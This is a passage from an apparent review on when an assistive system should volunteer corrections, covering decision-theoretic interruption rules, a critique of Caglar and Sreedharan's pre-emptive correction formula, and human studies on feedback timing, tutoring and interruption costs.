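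The alerts didn't fully replace the briefing, since everyone received at least some information in advance and the adaptive assistant relied on it. "Battery low" is enough for someone who already expects trouble with drone 3's battery, but anyone else also needs to hear which drone. The short alerts took 1.7 seconds on average and the full ones 2.8. The plain assistant always gave full alerts and had no time left to describe any of the 332 problems that arose late in its scenes.

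## The case for choosing the moment by expected cost

An assistant can choose when to speak by comparing, at every step, the expected cost of staying silent with the cost of a message, and speaking once silence costs more. With a fixed moment, it either briefs everyone in advance, which gives many people information they never needed, or waits for the error, when it may be too late to help.

This idea predates today's assistants. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) lists twelve principles for software that shares control with its user. Under the principles relevant to this comparison, a program should allow for uncertainty about what the user wants, weigh expected costs and benefits before acting, consider waiting until it will distract the user less, and ask when it is unsure.

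The example was LookOut, a Microsoft research program that scanned each email the user opened for signs that someone was proposing a meeting. It could then open the user's calendar and fill in an appointment. It estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted this help, based on training with about 1,000 sample emails.

The user either wants the help or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a utility, a number for how good it is. Let $b$ be what a user who wants the help gains if the program acts, and $h$ what a user who doesn't want it loses. Acting is better on average when $pb > (1-p)h$, or

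$$p > \frac{h}{h+b}.$$

If a wanted appointment helps the user three times as much as an unwanted one harms them, LookOut should act when $p$ is above 0.25. The designer no longer picks the threshold directly, and it can change from minute to minute. It rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted window then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry and would lose more by going without help.

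LookOut could also ask whether the user wanted an appointment. A question does less harm than an unwanted action but is less useful than a wanted one, so asking makes sense when the probability that the user wants the action is neither high nor low. In the kitchen, asking which oven the person is heading for would gain very little, because the question interrupts everyone and takes about as long as mentioning the oil. Asking would make more sense if there were thirty hazards and the answer narrowed them down to two.

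### What a delay costs

LookOut's threshold compares acting now with not acting. It leaves out the option of acting later, when the program may have more information or may have missed its chance. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel add time to the calculation in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a paper from the same period on when a computer should interrupt someone about a new email. The person will check their inbox eventually, so the only benefit of an alert is that they read the email sooner.

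In the simplest version of the model, an email loses value at a constant rate until someone reads it. Suppose it loses 2 units a minute and the person would otherwise look in 15 minutes. An immediate alert then saves 30 units of value, and the computer should send it if the interruption does less harm than that. If the person would look in 5 minutes anyway, the alert saves only 10 units.

By the same reasoning, an assistant shouldn't mention something the person is about to notice, such as the lit stove in the pasta task. Horvitz and colleagues also point out that several messages can share one interruption. This supports a complete correction, since a canoeist who hears about all three obstacles together is interrupted once instead of possibly twice.

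A constant rate of loss fits email better than the kitchen. In the kitchen, delay does no harm for the first few steps, but the whole task fails once the person walks through the door. An assistant that knows only the average loss from delay would miss this, so it has to consider what the person might do next.

### Estimating the chance of failure

Caglar and Sreedharan developed a method that does this for a person with a wrong picture of the task. It starts with the failure probability, which is difficult to calculate directly because even a small task can have far too many plans to list. They avoid listing them by building a combined version of the task:

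1. They include every fact twice, once as the person believes it and once as the assistant does. The floor by the right-hand oven is clean in the person's copy and oily in the assistant's.
2. They add a marker for failure, which is off at the start.
3. They let the person take any action that is possible in the person's copy. If the action is also possible in the assistant's copy, both copies change accordingly. If it isn't, the marker goes on and stays on.

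If a plan reaches the person's goal with the marker on, it looks fine to the person but will fail. The assistant can therefore estimate whether the person will fail by working out whether their actions lead towards "oven on, marker on" or "oven on, marker off". The calculation treats these as two goals the person might have, even though nobody intends to fail. Planning researchers call this problem goal recognition, and they already had programs that infer what someone is trying to do from their first few actions.

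Goal recognition needs an assumption about how people choose plans. Caglar and Sreedharan assume that the person is noisily rational, meaning they usually prefer shorter plans but sometimes take longer ones. The probability of a plan $\pi$ is proportional to $e^{-|\pi|}$, where $|\pi|$ is the number of actions in it, so each extra action makes a plan about 2.7 times less likely. If each oven had only one route and both routes took six moves, the failure probability would be 0.5. If the route to the left-hand oven took seven moves instead, it would be 0.73.

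The marker misses failures in which every action is possible but the goal isn't reached. Suppose the right-hand oven is unplugged and the person doesn't know. They can walk up to it and turn the knob, so every action is possible in both copies and the marker stays off, but the oven doesn't heat up. By the paper's own definition, this plan fails. Adding a final dummy action that is possible only if the goal is true in the assistant's copy would let the marker detect this failure.

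The method also assumes that the assistant knows what the person believes. The system Hiranaka and colleagues tested with the cooking game infers false beliefs by comparing a person's attempt with an expert's. That could supply the information, but only after the person has made an attempt.

### Looking one step ahead

Once the assistant has a probability that the person will fail, it can decide whether to speak. Caglar and Sreedharan describe this choice as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for making a series of decisions without seeing everything that matters. The assistant sees everything except the person's plan. At each step it can stay silent or give a minimal correction. A correction costs $c_E$. Entering a state from which the person can't reach the goal costs $c_f$, which should be much larger. All other costs are zero, and the best policy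 is the one with the lowest expected total cost.

Finding that policy exactly would take too long in most tasks, so they simplify the problem. They track only whether the person's plan will fail, not which plan it is. They assume that a person who receives a correction will succeed, so the assistant never has to repeat it. They also look only one step ahead, and assume that the assistant will speak then if the person hasn't already failed.

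Let $P$ be the failure probability, and let $q$ be the chance that the next step of a failing plan is irrecoverable. The estimated cost of waiting is

$$P\,[\,q\,c_f + (1-q)\,c_E\,].$$

The assistant speaks when this is greater than $c_E$, the cost of speaking now. If $r = c_f / c_E$ is the number of messages that would cost as much as one failure, the rule is to speak when

$$P\,(1 + q(r-1)) > 1.$$

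Treating $q$ as a probability among failing plans only is an interpretation, because Caglar and Sreedharan describe it just as the probability of the next state given the current one. It fits their explanation that the sum covers cases where the person's plan will fail. If $q$ also covered people with safe plans, it would be smaller and the assistant would be slower to speak.

The table gives the failure probability above which the assistant speaks.

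| Chance that a failing plan's next step is irrecoverable | Failure costs 2 messages | Failure costs 20 messages | Failure costs 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.095 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

If a failure is only twice as bad as a message, the assistant should send the message now only if it thinks the plan is more likely than not to fail, even when every failing plan would become irrecoverable at the next step. If a failure is twenty times as bad as a message and half of failing plans would become irrecoverable at the next step, a failure probability of about one in ten is enough to justify sending it now.

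When $q$ is 0, the assistant waits, no matter how sure it is that the person will fail. If it used only a threshold on failure probability, it would message the canoeist before she launched. But neither her first stroke nor entering a channel does any harm, because there is a landing place before each obstacle. Under the cost rule, the assistant stays silent until she is about to pass a landing place.

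In the kitchen, the same rule can make the assistant speak earlier than a simple threshold would. The person's first steps lead towards both ovens, so the assistant waits. At the door, anyone heading for the right-hand oven is about to go through the doorway, so $q = 1$. If the failure probability is then 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 keeps the assistant silent, but the cost rule has it speak if a failure is more than 2.5 times as bad as a message.

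The best argument for this approach is that one formula gives a late message on the river and an early one in the kitchen, without anyone deciding beforehand which is better. But the formula counts only failures and messages. If the canoeist goes left, she has to carry the canoe twice, and a message above the island would have saved her an hour. The formula gives that hour no weight because she still reaches the campsite. The answer also depends heavily on $r$, and whoever supplies it needs some idea of how much an interruption burdens a real person.

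### A test on simulated people

Caglar and Sreedharan compared the pre-emptive method with a threshold method that sends a message once failure is more likely than success. They used Elevator, Rovers, Gripper and a fourth family of planning problems, Zenotravel, in which aircraft carry passengers between cities. For each family, they paired five sets of false beliefs with five problems to make 25 cases. They set the cost of a failure at twice the cost of a message. The table shows the averages when they used a planner that always finds the shortest plan.

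| Problem family | Step at which the person fails | Threshold method speaks at step | Threshold method too late | Pre-emptive method speaks at step | Pre-emptive method too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 of 5 | 0.95 | Never |
| Rovers | 7.0 | 6.9 | 4.8 of 5 | 2.9 | Never |
| Gripper | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 of 5 | 1.2 | Never |
| Zenotravel | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.2 of 5 | 0.5 | Never |

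The pre-emptive method was also never late with a faster planner that accepts any workable plan, while the threshold method was late in 2.4 to 4.4 of 5 cases.

The pre-emptive method's apparent clear win doesn't show that it chooses its moment well, because it often sent its message almost as soon as the person started. In Zenotravel, the average message came before the end of the first step. An assistant that told everyone everything before they started would also never have been late. To show good timing, the simulations would have to count how often the method interrupts people who were going to succeed, and Caglar and Sreedharan don't report a false-alarm rate. No people took part, so nobody could misunderstand or ignore a message.

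The results also don't match the formula. With $r = 2$, the rule is to speak when $P(1 + q)$ is above 1. Since $q$ can't be more than 1, $P$ has to be above 0.5, and by then the threshold method would already have triggered a message. At this cost ratio, the formula as printed could therefore never trigger a message earlier than the threshold method, yet in the simulations the pre-emptive method did so two to four steps earlier on average. Perhaps the program calculated the next-step probabilities differently, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The results still show that speaking earlier prevented failures in these problems, but they are weak evidence for this particular formula.

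The threshold method sent its message slightly before the average failure in every family, yet it was too late in most cases. The paper may number the steps of messages and failures differently, or individual cases may vary widely around the averages.

Calculation time is a practical obstacle, because a rule that depends on catching the last safe step is no use if the person takes that step before the calculation finishes. The pre-emptive method took between 77 seconds and 30 minutes on average, depending on the family, and the threshold method took between 3 and 17 seconds. Neither figure includes the time needed to work out what to say.

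### Can the rule speak too late?

Caglar and Sreedharan sketch a proof that their simplified rule's estimate of the cost of waiting is never lower than the true cost under the best policy. If they are right, an assistant using the rule would never speak later than it would under the best policy, which would be valuable in tasks where a late message is useless.

However, the formula counts later messages only to people whose plans will fail, which assumes the assistant can stay silent with everyone else. The assistant may still be unable to tell the two groups apart when it speaks, in which case it will also interrupt people who were safe, and the formula omits those interruptions.

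A small example, which doesn't come from the paper, shows that this can make the assistant speak too late. Suppose a message costs 1, a failure costs 2.5, and the person has one of three plans:

| Plan | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | The first step is irrecoverable |
| B | 25% | The second step is irrecoverable |
| C | 50% | The person succeeds |

Plans B and C begin with the same action, so the assistant can't distinguish them until it is too late. It has three sensible options:

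- Speaking at once costs 1.
- Never speaking costs 1.25, because half of the people fail.
- Waiting one step and then speaking costs 1.375. A quarter of the people fail, which costs 0.625 on average, and the other three quarters hear the message, which costs 0.75.

The best choice is to speak at once. Under the rule, $P$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.5, so the estimated cost of waiting is $0.5 \times (0.5 \times 2.5 + 0.5 \times 1) = 0.875$. This is less than 1, so the assistant stays silent. After the first step, anyone with plan A has failed. One in three of the rest has plan B, so the estimate is $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2.5$, or about 0.83, and the assistant stays silent again. It never speaks, and half of the people fail.

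The claim also fails under the other reading of $q$, because the two estimates drop to 0.69 and 0.5. Giving later costs less weight, as POMDPs usually do, doesn't help either unless each step reduces their weight by at least 40%.

The theory assumes that failures cost much more than the 2.5 messages used here, but the problem remains even if a failure costs 100. Suppose plan A has a probability of 0.5%, plan B 10% and plan C 89.5%. The estimated cost of waiting is then 0.6, so the assistant stays silent for one step and speaks at the second. By then, one person in 200 has failed, and the expected total is almost 1.5, compared with 1 for speaking at once.

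The mistake in the proof sketch concerns an approximation called QMDP, which assumes that everything hidden will become visible after the next step. Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, illustrate its effect with a guessing game. A player guesses which of two equally likely states a system is in and gets 1 point for a correct answer. The player can also wait, but waiting reveals nothing, so the best they can expect is 0.5 points. QMDP assumes the player will see the answer after waiting, so its estimate for waiting is almost 1 point.

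So QMDP underestimates the cost of waiting, but Caglar and Sreedharan rely on it as though it overestimated that cost. In the example with three plans, QMDP assumes that after one step the assistant will know who has plan B and speak only to them. It therefore gives the same figure of 0.875 for the cost of waiting, when the true cost is 1.25.

If a message costs the same at every step, a different rule would provide the guarantee. Staying silent throughout costs $P \times r$ messages on average. Waiting one step and then telling everyone who hasn't failed costs $1 + Pq(r-1)$. The best policy that begins by waiting can't cost more than the lower of these. If the assistant speaks whenever both costs are above 1, it will never speak later than the best policy. That means speaking when the failure probability is above $1/r$ and there is any chance that the next step is irrecoverable. This rule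 sends more messages, since even a tiny chance of an irrecoverable step counts.

This doesn't change the advice in the kitchen example. At the door, the person's next step shows which oven they want, so an assistant that waits won't need to interrupt anyone who turns left. The original rule goes wrong when risky steps come one after another and safe plans look the same as failing ones for a while.

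### Treating silence as a choice with consequences

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that offer help unasked, defines the advantage of intervening as the value of the best available intervention minus the value of silence. Silence includes the option to keep watching and speak later. The assistant still has that option during the person's first steps in the kitchen, but the option loses most of its value once the person steps through the door.

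They also explain why a fixed threshold on the probability that someone needs help isn't always the best rule. Two people can be equally likely to need help, but the assistant may have a good suggestion for one and a poor suggestion for the other. Many systems rely on rules written by experts or on examples labelled "help" and "don't help", and Tang and colleagues note that the value of waiting is hard to express in these forms.

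That value is also hard to learn from experience, because an assistant finds out whether a person accepts its help when it speaks, but may never find out whether they needed any when it stays silent. An assistant that learns only from acceptances will favour moments when people readily say yes, which may not be when a message prevents the most harm.

*PASK* (2026) describes a system that chooses between silence, a quick explanation and fuller help each time it receives new text. Its stated aim is to maximise the total benefit of its help over time, minus a weighted penalty for unnecessary or badly timed interruptions. This is close to the comparison Horvitz proposed, extended to a series of decisions.

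Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, derive a threshold from the costs of a false alarm, $C_{FA}$, and of missed help, $C_{FN}$. Their system estimates the probability $p_{need}$ that the user needs help and the probability $p_{accept}$ that they would accept it, and speaks when

$$p_{accept} \geq \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + p_{need}\,C_{FN}}.$$

If the two costs are equal and the user certainly needs help, the system speaks when the user is at least 50% likely to accept it. If the chance that the user needs help is only one in four, the user has to be at least 80% likely to accept it.

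On a benchmark of recorded coding, writing and everyday activities, 23% of the system's offers were unwanted, compared with 52% for GPT-4o, an older general model without this threshold. Language models judged the offers, and human experts put the system's figure at 26%. But the formula helped only when the probabilities were reliable. On a model that Fu and colleagues hadn't trained to estimate them well, a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 score of 80.7, compared with 70.3 for the threshold that depended on $p_{need}$ and 46.8 for one based on the costs alone. A designer who doubts the assistant's probabilities may therefore do better with a fixed threshold.

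Their formula also keeps both costs constant during a task, though they acknowledge that the cost of missed help rises as a deadline approaches and the cost of a false alarm falls once someone is visibly stuck. An assistant using constant costs would have no reason to treat the last step before the one-way door differently from the first step into the kitchen.

*See, Foresee, Act* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explicitly forecasts the result of staying silent. From a few video frames of a customer in a shop, the system predicts what would happen if it greeted them, asked what they need, gave information, recommended something or held back, and then chooses one of these options. It made the preferred choice in 63.7% of 509 test scenes, compared with 45.4% without any forecasts. When the researchers removed only the forecast for holding back but kept the option,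 the figure fell to 47.9%.

Removing one forecast out of five therefore eliminated most of the benefit. This fits the idea that an assistant needs to predict what happens if it says nothing. But the researchers had trained the system to compare options that came with forecasts, so it may also have had more trouble with an option that lacked one. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two older general models, scored 69.0% and 69.7%, so the forecasts may mainly have helped a small model make up for its weaknesses. The scenes and preferred answers were mostly synthetic. Each scene involved a single decision, and Zhang and colleagues leave the value of waiting over several steps to future work.

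The drone-monitoring study by Das and colleagues, in which people caught more problems with the adaptive assistant than with the plain one, tested this kind of reasoning on people. The adaptive assistant chose a whole sequence of alerts, the one it predicted would give the listener the most accurate picture of the current problems. Each alert took up speaking time that another alert might need. The experimenters had written the briefings, so they could tell the assistant what each person had been led to expect, an advantage that a kitchen assistant would lack.

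## How much of an early correction people absorb, remember and learn from

A complete correction helps the canoeist only if she takes in all three facts and still remembers them at the landing places. The planning methods assume that she does, because they treat an edit to her list of facts as immediate and permanent. Experiments with people give less reason to assume this, although few tested quite this situation.

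### A rover's plan, explained whole or in parts

Zakershahrak and colleagues ran an experiment that compared giving a full explanation in advance with spreading it through the task. Participants supervised a simulated rover as it collected soil and rock, photographed targets and sent the results to a lander.

The researchers deliberately left out of the introduction that the rover has limited storage and memory, and that it must calibrate its camera for a target before photographing it. Without these facts, some of the rover's sensible actions look pointless. Participants watched 30 actions and marked the ones they found questionable. Only two deserved marking, both random actions that the researchers had added to the plan. Participants also had to solve three spatial puzzles, which made the job more demanding.

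The researchers recruited 150 people and divided them equally between five versions. One version explained everything before the rover set off, using the shortest explanation that makes the rover's plan look best. Another cut up an explanation of this kind at random and spread the pieces evenly through the plan, whatever the rover was doing. The other three sent each part just before an action that needed it, but they had different rules for when an action needs explaining:

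- The prefix method requires the whole plan so far to match what the person would expect, and to go on matching after every later message.
- The next-action method requires only the next action to make sense. It suits someone who is too busy to look back over what the rover has already done.
- The any-prefix method allows for several plans being equally good. It sends a message only if none of the best plans, as the person sees the task, begins the way the rover's plan does.

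Suppose the rover could photograph either of two targets first at the same cost. If the person expects it to start with the left one, the first two methods may explain why it starts with the right. The any-prefix method gives no explanation, because either order looks fine.

The parts can depend on each other because a later fact can make an earlier action look wrong. For example, if the rover takes two photographs and then stops to send them, the assistant might explain that the rover has limited memory. The person may then wonder why it didn't send the first photograph straight away, so they also need to know that the memory holds two.

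The prefix method avoids this by working backwards from the truth. It finds the largest set of facts that can wait without ever making the start of the plan look wrong, and sends the rest first. This search is slow, so Zakershahrak and colleagues used a shortcut that builds the messages in order and backtracks when a later one makes an earlier step look wrong. The assistant then has to prepare every message before the rover starts, even though it delivers them along the way.

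| | Whole, in advance | Random pieces | Prefix | Next action | Any prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts explained | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Average facts per message | 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| Valid responses | 19 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Share of actions judged correctly | 0.804 | 0.746 | 0.858 | 0.852 | 0.872 |
| Actions questioned (2 deserved it) | 7.3 | 8.8 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

People who received well-placed parts judged the actions more accurately than the other two groups (p < 0.001) and reported a lower workload. The three ways of placing the parts did about equally well. Random pieces did worse than the whole explanation, so breaking up an explanation doesn't help by itself. Placement probably mattered more than size, because the random pieces contained only one fact each and did worst. Zakershahrak and colleagues, however, suggest that performance depended mainly on the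 size of the parts.

These results provide little evidence on whether people notice real errors. Zakershahrak and colleagues kept only the 94 people who spotted both random actions, so the differences in accuracy come from how often people doubted sensible actions. People did this about five times each after the whole explanation and about three times with well-placed parts. The researchers excluded 11 of the 30 people who got the whole explanation, 11 who got random pieces, and 10, 12 and 12 from the three groups that got well-placed parts. If timing had helped people spot the random actions, the researchers should have excluded fewer people from those three groups.

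The participants were also judging a robot's plan instead of carrying out their own. The assistant knew every action in advance and could place each part exactly, whereas an assistant advising the canoeist can't be sure which channel they will choose. Hearing about the camera late did no harm because the rover had already planned for it, but someone who makes their own plan may need the fact much earlier.

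The experiment suggests that people can struggle with a correction containing as few as five facts, at least when they are also solving puzzles. Someone with no other task might manage five easily.

Spreading an explanation out can also make it longer. In simulations of five other rover problems, the whole explanation contained 3 to 6 facts. The next-action method sent 7 or 8 in total, though rarely more than one or two at a time. The any-prefix method needed only 2 to 5, because it left out facts that would only rule out equally good plans.

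### Putting the facts in order

Even when a correction is given all at once, the order of its facts can affect how a person takes it. In an example from *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020), Amy suggests to her friend Monica that they visit an outlet store. Monica replies that her car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and finally that it is a holiday and the shops are closed. Amy is annoyed because the first two facts made the trip seem more likely before the third ruled it out.

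The researchers argue that people replan while they listen instead of waiting for the end. The effort of understanding a fact therefore depends on what the listener has in mind when it arrives. If $M_i$ is the person's task model before fact $i$, and $\rho(M_i, M_{i+1})$ is the effort of updating it, the best order is the one that minimises

$$\sum_i \rho(M_i, M_{i+1}).$$

They estimated $\rho$ from the order in which people chose to explain things in a scavenger hunt. Changes to the listener's plan mattered a great deal, both there and in an escape room game. Explanations in the resulting order led to better performance and a lower mental load than two alternatives.

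The canoeist's three facts show how this could work. If she hears about the tree first, she decides to take the right-hand channel, and hearing about the bridge and the gate doesn't change her mind. If she hears about the gate first, she plans to go left, then has to drop that plan when she learns about the tree and the bridge.

### Manuals and help in context

*The Impact of Tutorials on Games of Varying Complexity* (Andersen, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2012) compared early and late instructions on a much larger scale, with more than 45,000 new players of three video games. Some players got a manual before they could start, some got a short message about each concept in the first level that required it, and some got no instructions.

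The timing mattered only in Foldit, a complicated game where players fold models of proteins with unfamiliar tools. The typical player completed four levels without instructions, five with the manual and seven with help in context. In the two simpler games, a laser puzzle and a jumping game, neither kind of instruction led people to complete more levels or play for longer. Andersen and colleagues think that those players learned by experimenting. They add that people who bother to download Foldit may be more patient with instructions.

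The Foldit manual came in four chapters, one every four levels, so it wasn't purely an early message. Players could also close it without reading it. This makes the comparison less useful as a test of memory, but people can ignore an assistant's briefing too. A more serious limitation is that players were free to leave, so the number of levels they completed reflects how long they stayed interested as well as how much they understood. A rescue worker, by contrast, is unlikely to give up because the instructions are dull.

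White (2012), in *L2P NOOB*, also favours help at the moment of use. Novice players were more motivated and mastered more of a game when instructions appeared as they were needed and faded as the players learned.

Much of the help in Foldit explained how to use a tool or move the camera. Kester and colleagues would also leave such details until people need them. The result therefore supports giving instructions on how to do something late, but not delaying explanations of why things work.

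### Whether a correction lasts

A person can understand a correction and still forget it. In the drone-monitoring study by Das and colleagues, people had to remember each briefing for only about 17 seconds, whereas the canoeist may have to remember hers for an hour.

For longer periods, the clearest evidence on timing comes from research on misinformation. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people 18 true and 18 false headlines and asked them to rate each one's accuracy. Some people saw a "true" or "false" tag immediately before each headline, some with it, and some just after rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

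People who had seen the tags after the headlines misjudged headlines 25.3% less often than the control group. Tags shown with the headline reduced mistakes by 8.6%. Tags shown before the headline increased mistakes by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other.

Brashier and colleagues conclude that people store both a false claim and its correction, and that the correction fades. If false beliefs lasted because people refused to give them up, a tag shown before the headline should have worked best, since readers would never have had to change their minds. A tag shown after readers rate the headline acts as feedback on their own guess, which makes it easier to remember, especially if it surprises them. Readers who see "false" first may pay too little attention to the headline to connect the two later.

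The effects on false headlines alone were small. Tags after the headline lowered the average rating by 0.12 points on a four-point scale and tags alongside it by 0.08, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Tags beforehand worked less well than either. For true headlines, tags afterwards had a clearer advantage.

In this experiment, "before" means before the person has seen the false claim, so the result is not evidence against a briefing like the canoeist's. She already believes that both channels are clear when her assistant corrects her on the riverbank. Although the correction comes before she sets off, it is closer to a tag that follows the headline. The experiment may even suggest a better briefing, in which the assistant asks which channels she thinks are clear and then corrects her answer.

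*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, another study of warnings before, during and after false news stories, also found that the effect was brief. Its advance warning was hard to miss because it covered the story until the reader clicked to acknowledge it. Even if an assistant makes someone press "OK" on a message, they may not remember it.

A test given right after a briefing can also be a poor guide to what people will remember later. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes a campus AI tutor called CourseChat, cites experiments by Roediger and Karpicke in which people studied prose passages. People who reread a passage could do better at first, but those who practised recalling it remembered more later. CourseChat therefore gives students practice attempts, though its developers say they don't yet know whether these improve retention.

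By the same logic, an assistant could have the canoeist repeat the three obstacles before she launches. This would take longer than telling her, and a reminder at each landing place might work better.

### Immediate and delayed feedback in computer tutors

Teachers have a similar problem, which education researchers call the assistance dilemma. Students get stuck if a tutor says too little, but they may not learn to do the work themselves if the tutor says too much.

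*Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment with software that taught the programming language LISP. Students worked through five lessons with one of four versions of the software, then took two tests without it.

| How the tutor responded to errors | Average test score |
|---|---|
| Explained each error at once and required a correction | 55% |
| Marked each error at once but let the student decide when to fix it | 55% |
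| Explained errors only when the student asked | 58% |
| Revealed only whether a solution was correct, when asked | 43% |

The timing of the help did not significantly affect how much students learned, but it did affect how fast they worked. Students who were corrected immediately were quickest, and those with the most limited version of the help took about three times as long. The latter group also failed to solve a quarter of the exercises, which probably explains their lower scores. Corbett and Anderson compared four kinds of feedback again in *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring* (2001), and immediate feedback still produced the most efficient learning.

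When students had to request feedback, they waited until they had a complete draft in 90% of exercises. When the tutor marked errors unasked, students fixed 80% of them immediately. An assistant therefore has good reason to volunteer information, because even people who expect to make mistakes and can get help with one click often don't ask in time.

The researchers also compared explaining an error with just pointing it out. With explanations, students made errors on 15% of steps instead of 22%, and fixed 65% of their errors at the first attempt instead of 38%. But they did no better on a later quiz or the final exam. In a geometry tutor, explanations that addressed students' particular misunderstandings did improve their final results.

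*Cognitive Tutors* offers a plausible reason for the difference. The LISP students did enough exercises to master the material with or without explanations, so the explanations only saved them time. The geometry students had a fixed number of problems, and some could finish them without correcting their misunderstandings. Someone making a single trip gets even less practice than the geometry students, so a good explanation may help them more than the LISP results suggest.

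### Robots and language models as tutors

Recent studies suggest that the right amount of detail depends on how soon the person has to act. In *Real-time cognitive-affective dynamics of failure feedback in a technology-based learning task* (Ackermann, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot taught 90 adults by giving them instructions in Swahili, which none of them knew. They had to work out where to put a bottle, a cup and a book.

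After a mistake, the robot sometimes gave a hint about the task or asked the learner to think about their strategy. Both kinds of feedback made the next answer more likely to be right. For one group, the robot tailored its messages to the learner's errors and earlier steps, for instance by pointing out that they had already tried a position. Tailored hints about the task were less useful for the next attempt than general ones, but tailoring the messages improved performance overall.

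The tailored messages were longer, and Neuroscience News' *Detailed Robot Feedback Can Overload Human Learners* reports that the researchers think people may have had too much to process right after an error. If so, detailed feedback is better given in a pause between attempts than in the last second before a mistake. The canoeist may get only one attempt at the gate, so she needs a message she can use immediately. Ackermann and colleagues also found that people with higher cognitive ability gained less from hints about the task, while bored people gained more, so one length probably won't suit everyone.

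*It's Complicated* (2026), a study of feedback from language models in a programming course, found a similar pattern. After longer feedback, students' next submissions were less often correct, and the students needed more time and attempts. A model may write more when code has more errors, so this doesn't prove that the length did the harm. *Cognitive Tutors* describes an older experiment with an algebra tutor that directly compared short and long messages. Students did slightly better with the short ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

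An assistant can also delay the answer instead of shortening it. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026) contrasts feedback that gives the correct answer immediately with layered feedback that gives it later. An immediate answer may tempt students to copy without thinking, but there is good evidence that detailed feedback that includes the answer helps people learn. Layered feedback makes sense for an exercise that someone can repeat, but a driver approaching stopped traffic needs the answer first.

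Even good feedback also doesn't help people who ignore it. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) found benefits among trainee tutors who chose to use a language model's feedback. Those tutors may have been more motivated than the rest, so the same feedback may not help someone who never wanted it.

### When a harmless error teaches more

If people remember a correction better after making a mistake, an assistant might sometimes do well to let them make it. Metcalfe (2024) reports that making an error usually helps people remember the right answer, as long as someone then corrects it. Research has largely not supported teachers' earlier fear that errors would become habits.

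The LISP results are a reason for caution, since students learned about as much whether the tutor corrected them immediately or waited. Mathan and Koedinger, in *Fostering the Intelligent Novice* (2005), argue that the debate puts too much weight on timing. They would let students make errors that a sensible beginner might make, then guide them to find and fix those errors. The tutor still responds promptly, but it does not treat every wrong step as a failure.

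Whether an error is worth allowing also depends on what the person would learn from it. If Alice opens the wrong cupboard, she learns only where one bowl is today. The novice cook would gain more from a lasting lesson, because the same false belief about microwaves would cause trouble again.

A rough calculation, which doesn't come from any of these studies, shows how quickly the case weakens as errors become more costly. Suppose an error costs as much as $r$ messages, and the person will face the same situation $n$ more times with the assistant present. If the assistant prevents the first error, the person needs another warning with probability $w$ each time. If they make the error and then hear the correction, the probability falls to $e$. Letting the error happen saves $n(w-e)$ messages on average, so it is worthwhile only if

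$$n(w-e) > r.$$

If learning from the error lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.25, and an error adds two messages, allowing it saves messages overall after more than 8 further occasions. If an error adds 100 messages, it takes more than 400 occasions.

If the assistant won't be there later, each repeat results in an error instead of a message, and the condition becomes $n(w-e) > 1$. With the same probabilities, more than four further occasions would be enough, however serious the error. But meeting this condition doesn't always justify allowing the first error. If a trainee surgeon were allowed to make one bad cut to prevent several later ones, the first patient would be harmed for the benefit of others, and the surgeon could learn the same lesson on a simulator. After a car crash, the driver may have no further occasions to apply the lesson.

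## What an interruption costs the person

Even a warning that prevents an error burdens the person who hears it. Caglar and Sreedharan's cost rule represents this burden with a single number, $c_E$, which is the same for every message at every step. The actual burden has at least five parts: time to read or hear the message, time to get back to work, any extra errors, annoyance, and less willingness to listen next time. Researchers can measure the first three with a stopwatch and an error count. They mostly have to ask people about the other two, and the answers often don't match the measurements.

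### Messages during a task and between tasks

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, covered most of these parts in one experiment. Fifty people did 18 computer tasks of about half a minute each, such as adding four numbers in their heads or filling in a form. Twelve times, a window appeared with something unrelated, either a news summary that needed a headline or a question about trading shares. For half the people, the window appeared midway through a task and covered their work, and for the other half it appeared between tasks.

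| | Window during a task | Window between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per ten tasks | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Annoyance (scale of 1 to 25) | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| Rise in anxiety score (scale of 20 to 80) | 11.7 | 6.3 |

In the group that got the window during tasks, people spent about 24 seconds on each news summary and then needed 4.4 seconds more than usual for the task itself. So when a message is long, the message itself takes up most of the lost time. Average time per task didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people's speeds vary too much for such a small effect to show.

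People in the group with mid-task windows made twice as many errors overall as the other group, but they made no more on the tasks that a window interrupted than on the ones they finished uninterrupted. Bailey and Konstan think these people were holding some attention in reserve for the next window. If that is right, an assistant that interrupts often also makes people worse at everything they do between its messages, and a fixed penalty per message doesn't account for that.

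The cost also depended on the task.

| Task, hardest first | Extra time on interrupted tasks | Extra annoyance compared with a window between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding four numbers | 24% | 68% |
| Reading a passage | 7% | 31% |
| Counting one word in a table | 27% | 106% |
| Answering questions about a tournament chart | 10% | 41% |
| Ticking every copy of a word | 16% | 50% |
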